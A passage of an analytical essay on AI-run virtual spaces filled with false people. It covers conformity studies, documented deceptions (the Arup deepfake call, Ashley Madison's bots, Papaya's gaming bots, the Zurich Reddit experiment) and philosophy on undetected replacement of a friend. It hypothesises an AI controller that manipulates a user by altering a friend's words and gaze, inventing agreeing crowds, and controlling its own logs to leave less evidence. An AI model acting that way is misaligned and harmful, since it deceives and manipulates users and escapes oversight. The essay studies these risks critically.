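Most of these groups were openly artificial, but Clara's friends would seem to be real people. According to one theory, the threshold model of social influence, this would make them more influential. *Moral conformity in a digital world* explains that in this model, the more strongly people feel that someone is with them, the more a virtual character influences them. That feeling depends partly on how strongly they believe a real person controls the character and partly on how realistically it behaves.

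Some findings fit the theory. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people generally feel less pressure to conform to machines than to other people, but that the pressure can grow when robots look or act more human. One experiment it cites suggests that people may not treat agreement among several AI agents as extra evidence, because they think of AI as a tool for searching or calculating. Such people would give six programs roughly the right weight in the calculation above if they knew they were programs, but not if they mistook them for six strangers. Even an involuntary response can depend on real company. In *Contagious yawning in virtual reality*, another person's actual presence affected how people caught yawns, but simulated company did not.

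*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which people had to work out for themselves who was human. Participants exchanged short expressions with partners, and the researchers varied the proportion of AI agents. Afterwards, each participant saw nine of their own exchanges again, guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's expression. People resisted expressions they thought came from an AI. They were also drawn to expressions close to the group's norm, and this pull grew stronger as the share of agents rose and the range of expressions narrowed.

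An agent that people take for human would avoid the resistance and still add to the pressure. The judges in the Turing tests were poor at spotting such agents, so a café full of them could be quite effective. But the questionnaire can't show that people resisted because they thought a machine had written the expressions. They may have disliked an expression first and decided for that reason that a machine had written it.

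A cleaner test would keep the agents and their words the same, and vary only whether participants were told that the agents were human. In the comparisons above, the robots, language models and human actors differed in their tasks and behaviour as well as their labels.

In the human part of *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), each participant joined a video call with six actors. The actors all gave the same prepared answers, right or wrong, and the participant always answered after four of them. An AI controller wouldn't need the actors, and it could arrange the speaking order by briefly delaying Alice's voice whenever she tried to answer early.

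### An altered friend in an invented crowd

Asch's finding about allies explains why a controller has reason to use both methods together. Suppose six invented guests tell Alice to sell, and then Ben says, "I wouldn't sell it." A single ally like Ben can weaken the group's pressure on her, and he matters more than a stranger would because she trusts him. A controller that can only invent people can't change what she hears him say. One that can also alter him can make him appear to agree with the others, or keep his words but make him look away as he says them, so that he seems unsure.

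The alteration might need to last only a few seconds, which would give Alice much less to notice than a replacement that talks to her every week. She could still expose it by phoning Ben and asking about his advice.

The controller could also use what it knows about Alice to choose the crowd. If the difference between 58% and 8% in the 1990 experiment holds in a café, six people who seem to share her background and worries would influence her far more than six people from a group she doesn't identify with. If she learned that they were programs, she might see them as outsiders, and their influence could fall just as sharply.

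None of the experiments described here combined an altered friend with an invented crowd, so we can only guess at the total effect. The two methods could interfere with each other. A friend who never looks away and six strangers who always agree might seem creepy to Alice, especially if she had noticed only one of these things on previous evenings. Unlike Asch's participants, she can also move to another table, although the controller decides who is sitting there.

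The experiments also lasted minutes and required very little of the participants. Bailenson and Yee's character spoke for 195 seconds, and the students gave up nothing by agreeing with it. Many of the participants were students, who had no history with the speaker and no reason to think about the message again. Selling a flat, by contrast, takes months and involves an estate agent, a buyer and probably a phone call to Ben.

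These sessions were too short to show what would happen over several years of Thursday meetings. Alice might get used to Ben's unusually attentive gaze and stop responding to it. But a small push every week could add up, particularly if she repeated the crowd's opinions to her friends outside the café and then heard them back from people she had good reason to trust.

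## Recorded cases of spaces filled with false people

Criminals and companies have surrounded people with false companions for far longer than the few minutes of a typical experiment, and with real money at stake. The cases below are the closest thing to a record of what happens when whoever controls a space fills it with false people, including how long the deception lasts and how it is discovered. None of them took place in a headset, and most needed little or no AI.

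### A meeting of false colleagues

In January 2024, an employee in the finance department of a Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from his company's chief financial officer in Britain. He had doubts until he joined a video meeting with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). A Hong Kong police officer later told reporters that everyone the employee had seen in the meeting was fake, according to Gangcuangco in *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*.

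The company was Arup, an engineering firm that worked on the Sydney Opera House. It confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the criminals had used fake voices and images. According to Business Insider India, the police said the criminals had made the imitations from publicly available video and audio, and Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. So the criminals only had to control what one man saw and heard during one meeting.

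The false colleagues probably mattered as well as the false boss. All their reassurance came from the same criminals, which makes the meeting a small Sybil attack.

The deception lasted about a week, until the employee checked with Arup's head office. This out-of-band check, like Alice's phone call to Ben, exposed the deception at once, but he had already sent the money.

Criminals used nearly the same method in Singapore in March 2025. Singapore's police reported that the finance director of a multinational company joined a video call with imitations of its executives and transferred about US$499,000. According to the police, the director became suspicious because the callers asked for another US$1.4 million, not because of any visible fault in the imitations. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment.

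### Members who never existed

Intruders have to finish before the victim talks to someone else, but the company that runs a service can keep false people on it for years. Some companies that ran dating sites had a strong reason to do so.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its first case against a dating service in 2014. JDI Dating, based in England, ran 18 dating websites. The FTC (2014) alleged that as soon as a new user set up a free profile, messages arrived from people who seemed to live nearby and want to meet. To reply, the user had to buy a membership for $10 to $30 a month. Almost all the messages came from computer-generated profiles that JDI called "Virtual Cupids".

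JDI marked each false profile with a small "v" inside a "C", but the FTC thought users were unlikely to see or understand it. According to ABA Journal's account of the complaint, in many cases users couldn't see the mark until they had paid. JDI agreed to pay $616,165 and to tell potential members clearly about any virtual profiles. Its lawyer said the company had not admitted wrongdoing. When the FTC announced the settlement, it did not say how long the practice had lasted or how the agency had learned of it.

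Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, had far fewer women than men. Americans created about 15.8 million male profiles there and 3.2 million female ones, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). The agency alleged that staff supplemented these with "engager profiles". There were 28,417 of them in 2014, all but three female. They sent winks, automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits in their accounts, and many of these men then paid to write back.

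Staff built these profiles from the photographs and personal details of members who had been inactive for at least a year. A man might have been looking at the face of a real woman who had once used the site while a program flirted with him. She presumably did not know that her photograph and details were being used this way, so the practice wronged both of them. It falls somewhere between inventing a person and impersonating one.

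The number of false profiles is a poor measure of how often members encountered them. Even 28,417 is less than 1% of the female profiles that Americans had created, but a program can write to everyone who signs up. Courthouse News reports that a member alleged in a class action that the company had created more than 70,000 female bots that sent men millions of messages. The claim is untested and may cover a different period from the FTC's count.

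The company shut down the profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014 and everywhere else by late 2015, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2016). Some American users exchanged messages with foreign bots until late 2015. The public learned of the practice only after hackers broke in during July 2015 and published the company's data. The class action quoted a programmer's comment, "let the engager find itself a man!", from the leaked code.

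The hackers objected to the company and wanted it to close the site. Without the hackers, members might never have learned about the false profiles, which the FTC said nobody could tell from real ones.

In December 2016 the company settled with the FTC and a group of states, again without a court ruling on the facts. The FTC (2016) announced a judgment of $8.75 million but suspended most of it, so the company paid about $1.66 million in total. The payment covered the false women, the security failures and other charges. The site had earned an estimated $47.4 million in the United States alone in 2015.

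### Opponents who were only scores

The fullest account of an operator using false people comes from a lawsuit between two games companies, Skillz and Papaya Gaming. Both run mobile games, such as solitaire and bingo, in which people pay an entry fee and compete for cash. Skillz opened its platform in 2012, and Papaya, an Israeli company, followed in 2019. A tournament needs enough players of similar skill at the same moment. A new company doesn't have them, and people don't want to join a platform with no other players.

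Papaya filled the empty places with bots. Each was only a username, a profile and a score that Papaya's software chose, not an AI that played the game. The legal scholar Tushnet (2026) reports this in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, drawing on the judgment.

Papaya used "liquidity bots" to complete tournaments so that customers could learn the result quickly and enter another. It used "tailored bots" to control where a customer finished, by making every other participant a bot and setting all their scores. A customer in a 20-player tournament could therefore be the only person in it. Papaya did this partly to give a win to people on a losing streak, so that they would keep playing.

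Tushnet reports that between 2021 and 2024, Papaya's platform had more than 13 million bot participants and about 11 million human players. Tailored bots played in over 630 million of 2.6 billion tournaments. More than half the human players entered at least one tournament that Papaya had arranged for them to lose, and more than 7.3 million entered at least one that it had arranged for them to win. Papaya advertised $6.7 billion in prizes but paid its customers only about $2 billion, because bots "won" most of the rest. These figures come from the judge's account of the trial evidence, which she had to read in Skillz's favour because the jury had sided with Skillz. Papaya did not dispute that it used bots from 2019 until at least November 2023, or that some of them controlled results.

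Players suspected that Papaya was using bots. According to Cote (2025), the federal judge's ruling that sent *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd et al* to trial, Papaya told complaining customers more than 200 times that it did not use bots. It closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions, one of whom, a founder wrote, "smells like trouble." It also removed posts about bots from its Facebook group.

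Executives then adjusted the bots to look more human, so that fewer players would notice them. One employee recommended that the bots win by smaller margins. Papaya had learned from the complaints which details gave the bots away, much as an AI imitating Ben could learn from Alice's hesitations. Papaya could see every complaint, but each player wrote in alone, and one who found no posts about bots might conclude that nobody else was worried.

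Papaya's witness called the denials an unfortunate mistake by an outside customer support firm. The company argued that bots reduced its income because they paid no entry fees, and that they increased the total prize money people received. It also argued that bots are so common in the industry that players expect them.

That last argument may have some merit. Skillz's expert surveyed 400 people who had played such games. After watching one of Papaya's advertisements, 45.8% thought the game had only human players, and after reading a description compiled from Papaya's own statements, 60% did. So even after reading the company's assurances, a large minority didn't assume that everyone was human. But nobody could have worked out from a general suspicion of bots which opponents were false, or that a particular loss had been decided in advance.

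In April 2026 a jury found Papaya liable for false advertising and awarded its competitor Skillz $420 million. On July 27 Judge Cote replaced that award with an order that Papaya hand over $719 million in profits. Two days later she refused to ban Papaya from using bots, because the violation was the false advertising, not the use of bots. She also refused Skillz's request for an on-screen message telling players about the bots and the denials, partly because nobody had established how many current players had seen the false advertising.

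Papaya is appealing the judgment. Its founder, Oriel Bachar, told Globes in *Papaya founder fights for the future of his gaming empire* that the company had acted with pure intentions and that the court had excluded critical evidence and testimony. Before the trial, Papaya's executives refused to answer questions, invoking their right not to incriminate themselves. A Tel Aviv court has halted collection in Israel until the judgment is final. In October 2026, a US bankruptcy court barred Papaya from moving money out of its American accounts except for certain routine payments, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026).

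Skillz's own promise of "NO BOTS" has not been fully tested in court. Papaya claimed that the promise was false, but Cote (2025), in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd., et al*, dismissed the claim because Papaya had no evidence that the promise had harmed it, so she didn't need to decide whether the promise was true.

Skillz made similar allegations about bots against another competitor, AviaGames. It won $42 million in that earlier case and later settled for $80 million, but the judgment was for copying Skillz's intellectual property, according to GamesBeat's *Skillz wins $420M judgment in lawsuit against Papaya alleging bot fraud*. The judgment did not establish that AviaGames deceived its players with bots.

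### False members in a debate

Researchers have also deceived an online community to study it. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Those who change their minds award the successful commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts that posed as ordinary members to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models.

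Some of the accounts claimed backgrounds that would make their arguments more persuasive. One posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model read the posting history of the person receiving the reply and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could appeal to them.

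The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI could be among people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Their draft, which was not peer reviewed, reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments, and that members never raised concerns that AI might have written them. Ordinary members comment casually and mostly as themselves, while the programs could invent whichever life story suited the argument. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from better arguments and how much from made-up life stories.

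The deception ended because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025. The moderators made it public in April and complained to the university. They said members came to the forum to talk to people and had not agreed to be experimented on. They added that the forum's rules required anyone using AI to disclose it. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone.

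The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. They argued that the public needed to know what malicious users could already do. The moderators' alternative partly addresses this defense, since it can measure how good an argument is, but it can't show whether a community would notice false members.

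Before the experiment, a university ethics committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

SocialAI, by contrast, lets users choose the kinds of artificial followers they want, such as fans or sceptics. The developer Michael Sayman released the app in September 2024 and presented it as a place to reflect and feel heard. It looks like an ordinary social network, but language models play every member except the user, who posts a thought and receives a stream of replies.

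Technically, this is close to a café full of Claras, but the user knows the followers are artificial, so there is no deception to expose. The app also shows that openly artificial company has some appeal, so a controller that wants only to keep Alice entertained might not have to deceive her. But the same followers would look no different on a network that claimed they were people, so the honesty depends entirely on what the operator tells the user. JDI's tiny logo shows that an operator can claim to have informed users while telling them very little.

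### What brought them to light

| Case | Who controlled the false people | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | Criminals | About a week | A check with head office |
| Ashley Madison | The company | Until 2014 in the US, late 2015 elsewhere | Hackers' leak |
| Papaya | The company | About four years | A competitor's lawsuit |
| r/changemyview | Researchers | About four months | The researchers' own disclosure |

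In all four cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the space or from the records of whoever controlled it. Papaya's players came closest to exposing a deception from within. They correctly identified it years before the trial, but they could not prove it and had complained to the company that was deceiving them.

No one uncovered any of these cases through statistics either, although statistics might have helped. A man on Ashley Madison who knew that men outnumbered women by five to one could have wondered why so many women were writing to him. But members didn't have the figures that the company had, and in its welcome message the company promised them thousands of women in their city.

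Two of the deceptions had at least partly stopped before the public learned about them. Ashley Madison had shut down its false profiles in the United States about a year before the hack, and Papaya stopped using bots a few months before Skillz sued in March 2024. A search of either service at the time of its exposure might have found few or no false people, but old messages, code and emails exposed the companies.

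Papaya's expert testified that the number of tournaments fell by only 20% after the company switched off its bots. By then, the bots had attracted enough real players to replace them. A controller could do the same in a new virtual world by filling it with invented guests in the first year and quietly withdrawing them as people arrived.

Skillz was unusually well placed to uncover such a scheme, while Alice has no competitor to investigate the café for her. Skillz was losing customers to Papaya, could pay lawyers for years, and could get a court to order Papaya to produce its documents. But Cote found that Papaya had obstructed this process, and Skillz learned only during the trial that Papaya had wrongly blacked out highly relevant passages.

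An AI controller might also leave less evidence. Many of the documents that damaged Papaya exist because its staff had to coordinate. Someone had to tell customer service what to say about bots, and an employee had to ask for less obvious margins. One AI that ran both the bots and the complaints desk would not need to send those emails. It would probably still leave logs, but it might control those too.

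### The cases nobody has found

A record like this can include only deceptions that somebody discovered, so it is a poor guide to how well such deceptions usually work.

Suppose that 100 operators fill their services with false people. Fifty are careless, and each has a 40% chance of being exposed. The other 50 are careful, and each has a 4% chance. On average, the public would learn about 20 careless operators and two careful ones. Someone who studied those 22 cases would conclude that about nine in ten operators were careless, although only half of the 100 were.

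The durations in the table have the same problem. Papaya's case shows that such a deception can last at least four years, but it isn't evidence that four years is typical, because the table omits any deception that is still running.

The record probably also overrepresents financial losses. Arup could count what it had lost, and Skillz could see its revenue fall. If a controller wanted to change Alice's beliefs, or just to keep her company, she might lose nothing measurable, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

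The Reddit experiment is a rare look at an undetected case, since as far as anyone knows, no member had exposed the accounts when the researchers came forward. If the researchers had kept quiet, readers might still take their comments for the sincere opinions of a counsellor and a rape survivor. Other forums may also have false members whom nobody has exposed, though the experiment doesn't show how many similar accounts other people are running.

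A platform could estimate the hidden number of fakes by planting some of its own. If it added 100 test accounts and users reported ten of them, users would seem to catch about one fake in ten. If they also correctly reported 30 fakes that the platform had not planted, there might be around 300 of those in total. The number would be higher if the others were better made than the test accounts, which seems likely when their makers have money at stake. The method also requires the platform to deceive its users for a while and then publish the result honestly, so it can't be used to check a platform that is itself under suspicion.

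## Whether undetected replacement is a harm, in argument and in surveys

Suppose the controller replaces Ben with an imitation, and Alice never finds out. The imitation is good company, gives sensible advice and turns up every Thursday for 40 years. Alice dies believing that she and Ben stayed friends. She has lost no money and felt no grief. Philosophers disagree about whether anything bad has happened to her.

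Their question is about Alice's welfare, meaning how good her life is for her. This is narrower than asking whether the controller did wrong, because the controller could wrong Alice without making her life worse, or harm Ben without harming her.

### Reasons to think Alice is worse off

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, pointed out that if what you don't know can't hurt you, then a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back has suffered no misfortune, as long as they are polite to his face and he never feels the effects.

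Someone who accepts this can still say that betrayal usually matters because people suffer when they learn of it. Nagel reversed this explanation, arguing that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad. If betrayal were harmless until discovered, that unhappiness would be hard to justify. If Alice found out after 40 years, she would be upset because she would think she had lost Ben 40 years earlier, and not only because the news was unpleasant.

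It is hard to say when Alice suffered this harm, because she never felt on any Thursday that anything was missing. Nagel replied that much good and bad fortune depends on a person's history and possibilities, not only on their state at a given moment. He imagined a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented baby. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune for him, even though he doesn't mind, because they compare his life with the one he could have had. Alice's life is also worse than one in which Ben kept coming.

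The example supports Nagel less than it seems to. The injured man loses decades of adult pleasures, so even someone who thinks only pleasure matters can call him unlucky. But Alice's evenings are as pleasant as they would have been without the replacement. The example shows that people can suffer a misfortune without minding it, but not that two lives can differ in value when they feel exactly the same.

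Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine is a more direct test. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back, and once inside you forget that you chose it. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a 1989 version in which you would stay for life. Everyone else can use a machine too, so you don't have to stay outside to help them.

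Most people say they would refuse. If they cared only about their experiences, they should accept, so the best explanation seems to be that they also value contact with reality. This argument is only an inference from what people say they want, though many philosophers have treated it as decisive.

Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman is closer to Alice's case. Two men die happy, each believing that his wife loved him, his children adored him and his business had succeeded. The first man's beliefs were true, but the second man's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner was stealing from the firm. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, reports the usual verdict that the first man had the better life, but disputes what it proves. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, writes that most philosophers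 assume welfare depends on more than mental states, and that such examples are the standard grounds for this assumption.

Unlike the businessman's wife, Ben has done nothing wrong. If Alice has lost something, it is Ben himself.

Another theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Alice wants to spend Thursdays with Ben. In the standard version, she must actually get this and not just believe she has, so the replacement harms her from the first week. Weijers objects that we should ask why she wants it. If the desire is arbitrary, fulfilling it may do her no good. If she has a reason for wanting the real Ben, that reason should explain the harm.

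These stories also combine being in a virtual place, being alone and being mistaken, which an AI-run world could separate. Alice has always known that the café is computer-generated, and she doesn't mind. She could spend an evening alone on a virtual beach and know that she was alone. But if the controller replaces Ben with a program that feels nothing, she is alone at the table and thinks she isn't. Being alone without knowing it seems much worse than merely being in a virtual place.

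In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects and that people can live good lives among them. If he is right, Alice's meetings with the real Ben in the café were genuine, and the controller ended them.

### The hedonist reply

Hedonists about welfare hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. They can agree that friendship is one of the best things in life because of how it feels, but they deny that Ben's presence adds anything for Alice beyond the experiences it gives her.

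Suppose two Alices have lives that match in every thought and feeling, but one meets Ben every week and the other meets the imitation. The second Alice is never lonelier than the first, and her memories are just as happy. A hedonist can ask anyone who says her life is worse for her which part of it is worse.

In one version of this argument, things that never reach us through our "veil of experience" do not affect our lives. A philosophy blogger replies in *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) that this confuses two meanings of "affect". Ben's absence may not change anything in Alice's mind, but she may still have a self-interested reason to care about it. The reply shows a gap in the argument, though a hedonist will deny that Alice has this reason.

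Most students in a class at Pomona College disagreed with Nagel's judgement, according to the teacher's notes, *Death Notes for December 1*. They thought that people who unfailingly act as if they like you are much the same, for you, as real friends.

Hedonists also have reasons to distrust the intuitions against their view. Weijers points out that we know about the affair and can't set that knowledge aside when we judge the businessman's life. The affairs we have experience of are also the ones that were discovered, which tend to end badly. We may not even believe the story, since a wife who was only pretending would probably hug her husband less tenderly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that when people compare a life of real achievements with one that only feels the same, they may be judging the real one morally better,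 because it does more good for the world, rather than better for the person living it.

Weijers's main objection is what he calls the freebie problem. The businessmen are equally happy, so someone who chooses the undeceived life gives up no pleasure. A person who is 95% sure that only experience matters should still choose that life, because there is a 5% chance that the truth is worth something. Someone who is almost certain that hedonism is true will therefore give the same answer as Nagel.

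A better test would require people to give up some pleasure to have the real person. Suppose that, if reality matters at all, having the real Ben there is worth ten pleasant evenings to you. If you think there is only a 5% chance that reality matters, you should give up at most half an evening's pleasure to have him there (0.05 × 10).

Weijers tells a story in which a deception makes someone happier. Jenny loves talking with her husband, Fred, about why they are both atheists. Fred secretly adopts a religion that celebrates marriage, keeps up the conversations for her sake and becomes a more attentive husband. They die together in a balloon accident, and she never suspects anything. Weijers asks whether she had a better life than another Jenny, who was less happy but whose husband didn't deceive her.

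He gives no survey results for this story. Some readers will choose the deceived Jenny, but her case is easier than Alice's because she still has Fred, who really loves her and is hiding only his religion. A controller that replaced Ben out of kindness would improve Alice's evenings but remove the person she came to see.

A hedonist who claims that Alice loses nothing if the deception lasts doesn't have to approve of replacing Ben, because nobody can guarantee in advance that she won't find out. Even at the lower weekly risk considered earlier, 0.1%, the chance that she finds out within five years is about 23%. Suppose that finding out would cause enough misery to cancel out the pleasure of 500 good evenings. The expected loss is then about 115 evenings. To make up for that over 260 Thursdays, even ignoring Ben's unhappiness, the imitation would have to make each one better than an evening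 with Ben by nearly half the value of a good evening.

### What the surveys found

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the experience machine because they don't want to give up the life they have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010, he published a study that reversed the scenario. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain has been plugged into a machine all your life. *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the original wording, in which the people responsible apologise for having connected you instead of someone else. You can return to your real life, or stay connected and have them erase your memory of the conversation. Some students read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

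In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to design a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones happened outside it. He must choose where to spend the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Participants said which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and friends. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland repeated the question but made both lives equally happy.

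Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, came closest to testing the replacement of a friend. He offered people a permanent place in a machine that contains no other real people but has "enhanced versions of all your favorite people". A second group read the same offer, but were also told that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever the participant decided.

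| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or go to prison | About 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or be rich in Monaco | About 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |
| Copies of friends, with the real friends still outside | 140 | 42% |
| Copies of friends, with the real friends already gone | 101 | 68% |

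De Brigard's results are easy to overstate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% of his participants chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison version, and it isn't surprising that people preferred a pleasant illusion to prison. The 50% result for Monaco came from only 24 students, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Weijers also objected that De Brigard had reversed the status quo bias instead of removing it, since the machine was now the life people already had. The story also didn't specify whether the other people in the machine were real, so some students may have chosen to stay with friends they assumed were real.

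Weijers changed Nozick's experience machine story in stages. Acceptance of the machine rose by about 16 percentage points when he removed details that might mislead people, by about 12 more when he asked what a stranger should do, and by another 12 when he gave the stranger, Boris, a life already divided between reality and the machine. But Rowland points out that Boris's case doesn't show that reality is worthless to people. Someone can value both reality and pleasure and still think a large gain in pleasure is worth more.

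When Rowland removed the difference in pleasure, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. This result is open to the freebie problem, because they could choose reality without giving up any of his pleasure. The form also gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which the encyclopedia treats as a serious flaw. Rowland had anticipated this complaint and had participants explain their choices. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The explanations suggest that people gave reality some value, but they can't show how much.

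In Weijers's 2019 survey, acceptance was 26 percentage points higher when the real friends had already gone. He concludes that people care more about their relationships than about reality. The result suggests that people would accept an imitation of Ben more readily if he had died than if he were at home wondering why Alice ignored him. However, no participant chose between a friend and an imitation with everything else equal. The machine would also have given participants a much more enjoyable life without illness, and those whose friends had gone had to choose between copies of them and never seeing them in any form.

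Participants also have trouble accepting the stories as written. In Weijers's earlier work, about a third of those who refused the machine seemed to reject part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality similarly misread or embellished the story, compared with 39% of other people.

These results are good evidence that the experience machine doesn't refute hedonism by itself. De Brigard still argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) that biases help explain why people refuse the machine. But the surveys can't show that hedonism is true, because an opinion can be right even if people hold it for bad reasons. They also provide little evidence about Alice, who never chose a machine and is wrong about one friend. A more relevant survey would describe her 40 years, vary how much happier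 the imitation made her, and let respondents answer that both lives were equally good.

The disagreement matters to a controller. In the 2019 survey, 58% of the first group thought a happier life among copies would not be best for them, so a controller can't assume that Alice would agree to exchange Ben for an imitation, even a delightful one.

### If the substitute is a person

An AI capable of playing Ben for 40 years might have feelings and interests of its own, though the discussion so far has assumed that it feels nothing. There is no agreed test for finding out. If it does have them, Alice has a friend with her who may know her better than Ben did, but she is mistaken about who that friend is.

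*We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI*, a LessWrong essay, argues that AIs can be real friends. The essayist asks readers to imagine discovering that their closest friend has been a robot all along. The essayist thinks most people would be confused but would still care about their friend, because the shared memories and emotional bond would remain.

This argument works better for Clara than for the imitation of Ben. If Clara turned out to be an AI with feelings, she would still be the one Alice had been meeting on Thursdays. But the real Ben got lost with Alice in Lisbon, not the imitation. Her affection began with him, and the controller transferred it to the imitation without asking her. She might decide to stay friends with the imitation, but she would also want to know what had happened to Ben.

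A commenter on the essay doubted that such friends would be independent. Developers could train an AI to seem independent because users enjoy that in a friend, but then its independence would exist only to please users. Ben comes to the café every week and could stop at any time. If the imitation can't stop, Alice is wrong to take its attendance as a sign of loyalty.

Another commenter asked whether it is a form of slavery to create a conscious being whose core motivation is to date you. The imitation of Ben would be in an even worse position, because it could never tell Alice who it was or anything about its own life, and the controller might delete it if she became suspicious. The controller could instead make it believe that it was Ben, for instance by copying an uploaded Ben. A copy that remembered Lisbon would have a fair claim to be Alice's friend, but the controller would be deceiving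 the copy as well as Alice.

Alice therefore loses less if the substitute is a person, but the controller could then wrong the substitute as well. In a virtual world with a million users, replacing five of each user's friends would require five million such substitutes.

In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), Yudkowsky worries about made-to-order romantic partners who feel nothing. He sets aside partners who can feel, since creating them raises separate objections. He thinks love is among the most complicated things people do, because each partner has to deal with another mind and shares some of its joys and pains. Made-to-order partners would remove much of that complexity from human life, and he fears that men and women might end up having nothing to do with each other.

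Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on deception, so it would also apply to artificial companions that are open about what they are. A partner without feelings can still be complex. One commenter compared such a partner to a chess computer, which can be a more interesting opponent than a person. An imitation of Ben that argued, sulked and changed its mind might keep Alice's side of the friendship as complicated as ever, though when it seemed sad, there would be nobody feeling the sadness she sympathized with.

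The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the harm to society more seriously. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), he compared programs that pass for human beings to counterfeit money and argued that they should be illegal. The comparison helps explain how undetected replacement could do harm. Someone who unknowingly spends a forged banknote loses nothing, but the forgery still adds to the money in circulation, which makes everyone else's money worth slightly less. Likewise, even if Alice's evenings with the imitation are harmless to her, she might otherwise have spent them with people who needed a friend.

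### What the controller does to Ben

The harm to Ben is easier to see. If he thinks Alice is ignoring him, even a hedonist will count his unhappiness as a harm. If he instead has an imitation of Alice for company, all the arguments about Alice apply to him too.

Ben also loses control of his likeness. The imitation uses his face, voice and past to give advice and make promises in his name without his involvement. If Alice sells her flat on its advice and regrets it, she will blame Ben. Nagel mentions a writer whose works people wrongly attribute to his brother after the writer's death. The writer never learns of it, but on Nagel's view it can still be a misfortune for him. Ben's case is the reverse, because people attribute to him words that aren't his.

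Nagel also thinks that breaking a promise to a dying man injures the man himself, even though he is already dead when it is broken. If that is right, the controller could wrong Ben by replacing him after his death. A hedonist would disagree, since Ben can no longer feel anything. Ben might also have given permission before he died, much as James Earl Jones's family did for the talking Darth Vader. That could allow the controller to use his likeness, but it wouldn't entitle the controller to hide his death from Alice, who would never get to mourn him.

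Even if Alice's life is no worse, the controller may wrong her by deceiving her. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant would object that she can't agree to an arrangement she doesn't know about. She tells the imitation secrets she meant for Ben, and she follows its advice because she thinks it comes from a friend who has known her for years. The controller has decided whom she confides in and whose advice she follows, while letting her think she made those choices herself.

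Someone who judges actions only by their effects on welfare could reply that a harmless deception isn't wrong. But whether this deception is harmless depends again on what welfare is. If welfare includes getting what you want, and Alice wants to know who her friends are, then the false belief harms her directly.

### Choosing to be alone, and choosing to forget

Some people might want a world of their own. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed that an advanced AI could give each person a simulated universe that matched their own values. Because people would not have to share a world, the AI would not need to reconcile their conflicting wishes.

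If Alice moved into such a universe knowing that her companions there were artificial, nobody would be betraying her. Yudkowsky would find it sad if humanity split up, but he admits that he can't show why his wish for people to stay together should bind those who don't share it. The objections to replacement are much stronger when the controller isolates people without asking them. A controller that cared only about pleasant experiences might do this if companions without feelings took less computing power to run than people.

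If Ben freely chooses to live alone in his own universe, Alice still loses him, although she knows it. Weijers's 2019 survey suggests that some people would stay while their friends were around but leave once their friends had gone, so the first departures could lead to more. People who would have preferred everyone to stay could end up alone. A dishonest controller could produce the same effect by telling Alice that her friends had already left.

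The case is harder to judge if Alice asks the controller to deceive her. Suppose Ben is dying, and she asks the controller to replace him after his death and then erase her memory of his death and of her request. Her consent makes this much better than replacing him without her knowledge, but it has a serious limitation. She won't be able to withdraw it, as people usually can, because she won't remember giving it.

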